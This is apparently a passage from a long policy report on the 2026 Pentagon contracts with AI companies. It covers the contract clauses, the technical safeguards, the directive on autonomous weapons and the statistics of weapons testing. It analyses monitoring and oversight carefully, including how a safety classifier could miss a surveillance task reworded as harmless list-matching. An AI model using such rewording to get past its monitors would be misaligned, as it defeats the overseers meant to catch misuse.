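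Past cases give little guidance on whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to make an unwilling company create a new product. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it did not normally make, but the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer.

Compelled retraining would also be hard to verify. An inspector can measure a steel plate from an unwilling supplier and know whether it meets the order. But if the Pentagon forced people to retrain a model over their objections, it would have to test the model for hidden faults, and its own lawyers had argued that such tests might miss deliberate changes.

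### Elected officials and the right to decline

Michael welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", MeriTalk reported. The principle is serious. If eight suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden uses, what a military unit could do would depend partly on whose model it had installed, and a supplier could lengthen its list after an election it disliked. Allies that relied on American protection would have reason to worry about suppliers' licence terms.

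The reply is that a company does not govern anyone by declining to sell. The Pentagon can use a rival, pay for its own model or accept the company's terms, as its officials accepted Anthropic's until autumn 2025. Other companies limit lawful killing by the state in much the same way. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer restricted sales of its products to stop American prisons from using them in executions, and states that wanted to continue had to look elsewhere. The comparison is weaker in war, because a base commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait, as a state planning an execution can. It is weaker still when only one supplier is suitable.

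The democratic argument is therefore strongest against limits that take effect after the armed forces already depend on a product. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject such limits at the start, or to demand enough notice to change suppliers. It is a much weaker reason to punish a company that refuses, because elected legislators also wrote the laws that restrict how agencies may exclude contractors. Thayer criticised Lin's ruling, but even he agreed with her that national security cannot become "a phrase that ends judicial review".

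Penalising a supplier may also deprive the armed forces of information about a product's weaknesses. When Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons, it was partly warning that its own product was not reliable enough. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work at major AI companies argued that the penalties would discourage open debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. A supplier that has seen how Anthropic was treated may still admit a weakness in private, but it has a reason to keep quiet if the Pentagon could see the admission as a challenge.

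### Putting the limits into law

Congress could set limits that do not depend on any supplier's bargaining power. It could bar the armed forces from combining commercial records into profiles of Americans, or require a person to approve each lethal attack, and the law would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought. Legislators could hear secret evidence before choosing the wording, and could write exceptions for cases such as missile defence, where a machine may have to react faster than a person can.

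So far Congress has found it easier to ask for information than to prohibit uses. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, part of the yearly series of laws that set military policy, requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such reports could show legislators where a system had failed, but a duty to report an attack or a fault does not prohibit any use of the system. The five-second rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would set a limit, but a narrow one that would not cover surveillance.

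Congress could also settle the argument over the 2018 law by adding a sentence on restrictions that a supplier discloses in its contract. Excluding them from the law would adopt Henderson's view, and expressly including them would confirm the majority's. Protection from designation would help a supplier keep its own terms, but it would not require the Pentagon to accept them. Congress could go further by directly banning a use. The ban would bind the Pentagon even under an "any lawful use" clause, because the use would no longer be lawful.

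## Suppliers that accepted "any lawful use"

Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline pass on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks the same day. Google followed in April. OpenAI and Google both let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, and said they shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The effect of their limits depends on the exact wording and on who runs the software, and only part of each contract is public.

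### What OpenAI's contract adds to the law

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted use for all lawful purposes but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into OpenAI's systems, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The next day OpenAI announced three "red lines" that barred using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract clauses it published are narrower than these promises.

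OpenAI's weapons clause stops the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore adds no requirement for human control beyond those the Pentagon must already follow. Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same as human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause hardly ever applies.

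Under the clause, the Pentagon also owes OpenAI a duty that officers already owe their superiors, so a breach would give the company grounds to end the contract. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the present standards would still bind the Pentagon if the government later loosened them. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with a weaker one, OpenAI could point to the date, and the Pentagon could reply that "policy" means whatever policy is in force.

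Altman also stated the principle more loosely than Anthropic did. He spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force", whereas Anthropic had asked for human oversight. The Decoder points out that a commander can take responsibility after an attack.

The original wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and listed the laws that the Pentagon would follow. Tech Policy Press objected that OpenAI was treating legal compliance as a sufficient safeguard, although the government's position implied that domestic mass surveillance is sometimes legal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the wording also left out location, browsing and financial records that agencies can buy from data brokers. After a public backlash, Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and on 2 March OpenAI published an addition stating that the system "shall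 not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

The addition looks like a real limit, because purchased records were the main example of what existing law fails to restrict. But the meanings of "intentionally" and "deliberate" are still open to argument. If an analyst following a foreign arms dealer asks the model to profile everyone the dealer calls, and 300 of them turn out to be Americans, the Pentagon will have profiles of them even though the analyst never set out to watch Americans.

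Altman conceded that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and said it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". In the Pentagon's view, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had discussed its concerns reasonably.

### Testing OpenAI's four safeguards

OpenAI relies on four safeguards: it runs its models only in the cloud, controls the safety stack, sends its own cleared staff, and can terminate the contract.

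Cloud-only deployment means that OpenAI does not install its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those inside drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that can still communicate could use a model on a distant server. A munition that circles for 20 minutes can wait 30 seconds for the server to label the vehicles below it. The model can also identify targets before launch. A planner could upload a day's drone footage, ask for the 40 objects most likely to be rocket launchers, and load their coordinates into 40 munitions. The model would stay in the cloud, and if an officer skimmed the list first, the Pentagon could say that the model had not "independently" directed the munitions.

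An inventory of the servers that hold the model would show whether the deployment is cloud-only, and the cloud provider could confirm it. Showing that no weapon acts on the model's answers would require records from the systems that receive those answers, and the Pentagon controls those records.

The safety stack is the safeguard that most clearly goes beyond Anthropic's arrangement, because OpenAI says it has full discretion over the stack. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that the stack's classifiers may block some of the model's actions as well as flag them. Such a classifier might catch a request to identify everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. It would be less likely to catch the same task if the user never mentioned the protest and asked the model to match two lists of phone identifiers, then sort the matches by home address.

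Rare violations are also hard to pick out from ordinary work. If ten of a million daily requests break the rules, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags one lawful request in 1,000 will catch nine violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it blocks everything it flags, about 1,000 lawful tasks will fail every day, possibly in the middle of an operation. If it only alerts a reviewer, someone with the right clearance will have to read more than 1,000 secret requests a day to find the nine. An outside tester could measure both error rates with a set of permitted and forbidden requests, but OpenAI has published no such results for the classified system.

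The Pentagon appears to have wanted a model that refused less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a freedom of information lawsuit, that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed on 6 February, showed OpenAI agreeing to a contract version with the same number as that one. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed the document was the final version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not. The Pentagon denied that any active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. It blacked out all the text in the matching section of the 27 February agreement before releasing it, so the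 released copy doesn't show whether the phrase was there.

OpenAI describes its cleared safety researchers as "in the loop", but nothing it has published lets them approve or block a use. The released documents give more detail about its engineers, who can work at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" and help government staff use the system, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An engineer at a command might notice that officers are sending the model's target lists straight to a strike unit, which is valuable information that Anthropic had no comparable source for that it could rely on. But her job is to make the software useful to those officers, and secrecy rules may stop her from telling managers in San Francisco who lack clearance. The safeguard would be more convincing if OpenAI published how her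 report would reach someone able to act on it, and whether the Pentagon could remove her for making it. The 27 February agreement has a section called "System Oversight" that might cover this, but the Pentagon redacted all of it.

The right to terminate depends on the other three. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". It would first have to learn of the use and show that it was a breach, which is difficult when the contract allows everything lawful. If OpenAI discovered in May that an agency had tracked Americans in March, termination could prevent further tracking but not undo what had already happened. OpenAI would also have to consider what the government did to Anthropic. A published procedure for suspending service while the two sides investigate would make the threat of termination more credible.

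### "Safety theater" and OpenAI's answer

In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked within days, Amodei called the deal "safety theater". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* reproduces his main charge, that OpenAI "cared about placating employees" while Anthropic "cared about preventing abuses". According to TechRadar, he doubted OpenAI's claims about a "safety layer" and thought "all lawful use" was unclear about surveillance. He wrote the memo hours after OpenAI won the work Anthropic had lost, and he later apologised (Fortune, 2026).

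Others made the criticism more calmly. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so the public had to take Altman, Trump and Hegseth at their word. (The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's, because other laboratories had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. As a comparison with Anthropic, this is a strong reply. The California court later found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means, and a filter that can block a request is a better safeguard than a prohibition nobody can monitor. "Theater" better describes the weapons clause, which reads like a firm limit but mostly repeats existing rules. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can yet judge whether the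 filter works.

### Google's classified agreement

Google's terms are known mainly from a report by The Information on 28 April, which relied on one unnamed source. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the report at first. A Pentagon official then confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

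The agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". According to TradingPedia, the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The reference to weapons expressly includes target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not mention. In a contract, "should" normally expresses advice rather than the duty that "shall" would create. The phrase about oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance is acceptable under human supervision. Axios reported that Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who objected that Google could not veto usage, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

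In mid-April, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reported that Google had proposed restricting use in autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop". If the reports are accurate, the final text replaced that fairly specific condition with "appropriate" oversight, which it didn't define.

Google's agreement further weakens its position by giving it no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requiring it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Such adjustments can have good reasons. A filter made for the public might block an estimate of how far bomb fragments will travel, which a planner needs to keep a strike away from a hospital. But relaxing the filter for that planner will also let the model answer someone choosing a bomb to destroy as much of a neighbourhood as possible. OpenAI says it would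 decide whether to make such a change, whereas Google has apparently agreed in advance to help.

The day before the deal was reported, more than 560 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signatories included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, and about a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise "occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This argument was better than the one Google's staff made over Maven in 2018, because it would apply even if everyone at the Pentagon meant well. Google could not honestly promise its staff that users were keeping to the limits unless it could see what they did on a classified network.

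In its defence, Google said it was one of many companies supporting national security, in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the protection of critical infrastructure. It told the Washington Examiner that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach", and that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Most military work is of the ordinary kind Google listed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Google's model, Gemini, saved staff thousands of hours a week, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). A company that refused all classified work would withhold translation and maintenance software as well as targeting software.

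Google did withdraw from a project that was more explicitly about weapons, a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had advanced in the contest before it told the government on 11 February that it was pulling out. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that an internal ethics review came first. The withdrawal became public on the same day as the classified deal. Google was apparently willing to sell a general model but not to build a control system for drones. That distinction is reasonable for a company deciding what its own engineers should make, but it does less to prevent harm, because a contractor with access to Gemini on a classified network could use the model to turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for drones.

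Turner had proposed a framework for military AI that included human control over targeting systems. A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat*, a Romanian report of Turner's interview with Business Insider. Turner resigned in June after Google signed the Pentagon deal. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted there would be no such deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the contracts in June. In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, explained their resignations to the BBC. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Kirsch as saying Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the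 Pentagon was using its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and protects staff who raise concerns.

### xAI and the vendors that followed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also made its classified agreement while the Pentagon was falling out with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that it signed "without apparent restrictions", though its contract is not public either. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the firms cleared, but little is known of their terms.

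The table compares the four model developers, with Anthropic's terms as they stood before the dispute. The entries for OpenAI come mostly from the company itself and those for Google from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted use** | Uses allowed by its policy, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | All lawful purposes, with a ban on intentional domestic surveillance and a conditional weapons clause | Any lawful government purpose, with two uses that "should not" happen without oversight | All lawful uses, with no known exceptions |
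| **Who controls the filters** | Anthropic trained the model, but no filter could block requests during use | OpenAI | Google must help change them at the government's request | Unknown |
| **Who can see use** | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | The Pentagon, and OpenAI to an unknown extent | The Pentagon, and Google apparently very little | Unknown |
| **Remedy for breach** | Complain, sue or end the contract | Terminate the contract | None reported, and no veto over lawful operations | Unknown |

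The Intercept found no section on oversight in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence about the two companies' classified deals, because in September the government had still not released their contracts for classified networks.

### How long it took to replace Claude

OpenAI could sign within hours of Trump's ban because the Pentagon had prepared alternatives. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had each held a prototype contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the Pentagon had begun working on a deal with OpenAI as its talks with Anthropic deteriorated.

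Moving the work took much longer. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as substitutes in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials expected to finish in October, after Hegseth's deadline at the end of August.

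In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Pentagon had used Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude was deeply embedded in the Maven Smart System. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are not "plug and play".

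The halt came eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Replacing Claude therefore took far longer than Unit 8200 apparently needed to move its stored data. This makes sense because another cloud can hold the same files, but a new language model gives different answers, which the Pentagon has to test in every product that depends on the old one. The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon expense and inconvenience, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a particular operation.

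The suppliers have since kept their military business. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), published on 1 December, describes Google's terms much as the press did in April. Reports since October mention no new Pentagon terms for either company.

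### Did the refusal change other companies' terms?

The replacement argument was right that others would take the work. Its second claim, that the replacement would be less careful, is harder to assess. If OpenAI's filters work, the Pentagon now has a supplier with looser prohibitions than Anthropic's but some means of enforcing them, which Anthropic lacked. Google and xAI appear to offer weaker protection than OpenAI does. But Anthropic could not have kept its old contract by staying, because the Pentagon had demanded that it delete both restrictions.

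The better argument against Anthropic's refusal is that it could have done what OpenAI did and accepted all lawful uses in exchange for a filter that it controlled. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms. Such a deal would have addressed Anthropic's inability to see or stop uses of its models. It would not have addressed Anthropic's complaint that the law itself permits too much surveillance, at least until OpenAI added the wording on purchased data, and Hegseth had announced the designation by then.

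That addition is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal helped someone else. Anthropic had made domestic surveillance a public issue, critics examined OpenAI's contract for the same weakness, and the Pentagon agreed to new language within three days. The Pentagon had a strong reason to agree, since a second public failure would have made its dispute with Anthropic look worse. If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" draft is right, though, it was already resisting the Pentagon over refusals by early February, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

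Any bargaining power the dispute gave suppliers does not seem to have lasted. Google negotiated two months after OpenAI and reportedly accepted less control over its filters. The public record does not show whether Google cared less about the filters or asked for more control and failed to get it. Its proposal for a human in the loop suggests that it asked for at least one stronger limit and did not get it. By April the Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI and xAI, so it could wait for Google, whereas it could not have waited for OpenAI at the end of February.

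## Testing an autonomous weapon before it is used

OpenAI's contract prohibits the Pentagon from using its system to direct autonomous weapons only in cases where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause's strength therefore depends largely on that policy, most of which is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive also sets out what the Pentagon must show about an autonomous weapon before soldiers use it. Because it is a policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

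### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which differ in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that an officer sends after six tanks she has seen on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself to them, but it would be autonomous if she sent it into a valley to attack any tank of a given model.

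Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must do so before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

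The directive exempts four groups of weapons from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people, and that an operator can intervene
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by stalling a boat's engine with microwaves

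These exemptions make sense for a base commander facing incoming missiles a minute away, and they remove only the senior review. Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests, and officials should record why they qualify for an exemption.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers a language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets to a planner, so the model would not need approval under the directive, even though its mistakes could kill people.

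The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the waiver and leaving key terms ambiguous. A waiver is defensible if troops under drone attack would otherwise wait six months for protection. But it removes a check just when commanders are under the most pressure to accept a bad weapon. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, so on paper even a rushed weapon has to meet them.

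### What the officials have to check

Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", account for risks to anyone who is not a target, and keep each attack within the area and time the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or wait for operator input. The officials also require a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review.

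Before a military fields an autonomous weapon, tests must have shown how it performs under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must be able to understand it and switch it off, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail. For a munition that circles in search of radars, the army might first explain how the munition will stay inside a ten-kilometre square for half an hour. Before fielding it, the army would have to show that the munition did so while an opponent jammed its navigation.

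The directive calls for "verification and validation", using "verification" in a narrower engineering sense. Engineers verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. Developmental tests look for faults while engineers are still building the weapon, and operational tests put it in realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use it. The directive requires all of this however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and requires further tests when the software changes.

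The 2023 version of the directive replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no affordable test can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who is trying to fool it, as Parnas had argued about missile defence. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It calls for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

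Outsiders cannot easily find out what the Pentagon's reviewers decided. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

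On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews to keep up with AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians or friendly forces, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to American forces.

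The deadline had passed, and on 27 September the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the Pentagon had still not released the new directive. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, but the latest version that suppliers and the public could read was from 2023. It is therefore unclear what "Department policy" now means in OpenAI's clause.

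A yearly review is a good idea for a technology that changes this fast. The rewrite is worrying because other Pentagon policy is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true because the doctrine is about the future.

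Congress could put testing rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defence bill contained detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version required the Pentagon to update its own directive and left it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### Cuts to the independent test office

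The directive relies heavily on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983. The office sets standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, approves the operational test plans of the programmes it oversees, and judges whether the weapons have met the standard. It exists partly to counter the pressure that schedules and budgets put on an army testing its own drone.

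On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited a review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help get the best weapons to soldiers quickly. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

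Counts of the testing office's staff before the cut differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 94 people, 82 of them civilians, while Breaking Defense reported 126 civilian posts with 106 filled. The unit-by-unit figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office has regained some posts, but unevenly. The cyber team had 10 posts before the cut and 9 by January, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5.

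The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Coverage is thinnest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on that route. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing for the rest, but the office does not approve their test plans.

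The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, including some in fields they did not know. They thought this raised the risk that soldiers would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and its evidence of harm comes mainly from staff accounts. Nobody has publicly traced a faulty weapon to the cuts, but the effects of having too few testers tend to be hard to see because the faults they miss do not appear in any report.

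### What a run of clean trials proves

Even a fully staffed office could show only that a weapon's error rate is likely to be below some limit, which depends on the number of trials. Suppose testers put a weapon through n independent, realistic engagements, in each of which it could attack the wrong target. If its true rate of wrongful attack is p, the probability that it makes no errors is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the testers need enough error-free trials that a weapon with an error rate of p would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time, which means (1 − p)^n must be 0.05 or less. When p is small, this takes about 3/p trials, so n trials without an error show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

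| Rate to be ruled out | Clean trials needed | Wrongful attacks at that rate, if the weapon attacks 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 every ten days |

The United States struck roughly a thousand targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, with people approving the strikes. At that pace, a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make an average of about one error a day. If each live trial costs $50,000, the 2,995 trials would cost about $150 million, and those in the next line of the table would cost ten times as much.

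If the weapon makes a single wrongful attack during the tests, the number of trials needed to show a rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. If engineers fix the fault instead, the weapon is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again. Passing doesn't show that the weapon is near perfect, because one that makes a wrongful attack once in 2,000 trials would pass the 2,995-trial test about 22 per cent of the time. A weapon that never fires would pass every time, so testers must also measure how often it hits the targets it should.

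Contractors can also make the statistics misleading by choosing which results to report. If a company tests 20 versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will complete 2,995 trials without an error. An official who sees only that version's results will believe the company has met the standard. Fixing the test plan in advance and keeping every result, including those from abandoned versions, protects against this.

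### When the trials do not match the war

The formula applies only if the trials resemble the weapon's real engagements. Suppose a weapon passes 2,995 trials in open desert, but a fifth of its real engagements take place in towns. The trials don't measure how it performs there. If it attacks wrongly in one of every 50 engagements in towns, its overall error rate is at least 1 in 250, four times the limit it appeared to meet.

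Trials also have to be independent. Simulation can produce thousands of them cheaply, and the directive encourages it. But 3,000 simulated runs built from 30 street scenes, with the cars moved a little each time, may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. Thirty trials without an error rule out only error rates of about 1 in 10 or higher. Simulation is more useful when testers repeat some of the scenes with the real weapon and find that the results agree.

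An enemy makes this much worse because it can choose the conditions. Suppose a pattern of stripes makes the weapon mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher, and one lorry in a million carries it. Testers will almost certainly never see the fault. An enemy who discovers it can paint the stripes on every aid lorry in a city, and within an afternoon the weapon may mistake almost all of them for rocket launchers. Gallego fears deliberately triggered incidents of this kind. A hostile team that spends a month trying to fool the weapon will find more of these faults than random trials, but if it finds none, that result doesn't justify a figure like 1 in 1,000.

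Updates cause a similar difficulty. A supplier that replaced its model every month would need 12 rounds of 2,995 trials a year, or almost 36,000 trials. Testers can skip some of these if they can show that a change, such as a new display font, cannot affect targeting. They can rarely show this for a retrained neural network, because retraining may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Because enemies adapt, the directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, but each reprogramming weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

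Pentagon test policy is not yet suited to software that changes often. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help plan programmes from the start and test each system repeatedly as it develops, partly on a "digital twin", or computer copy. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Monitoring after deployment can catch some problems that tests missed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's October survey of officials on ten AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and officials on four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction.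 However, the Pentagon division that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Language models are harder to test

A language model might be used in a weapon to turn a commander's words into instructions. For example, the commander might say "hit the launchers north of the river", and the model would send a list of coordinates to a group of drones. Testing the model involves all the difficulties above and some new ones.

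A model can give different answers to the same request, which complicates testing. Developers usually let a model choose among likely next words partly at random, but its answers can vary even when they turn this off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported that an open model with this randomness turned off gave 80 different answers to the same question sent 1,000 times. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes how the calculations are rounded. He also showed how to make the answers identical, though this slows the model down. Identical answers help investigators reproduce a failure, but a model can still give the same wrong coordinates every time.

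Testers have to repeat each order. If a model misreads an order once in 200 attempts, a tester who gives the order only once has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing the error.

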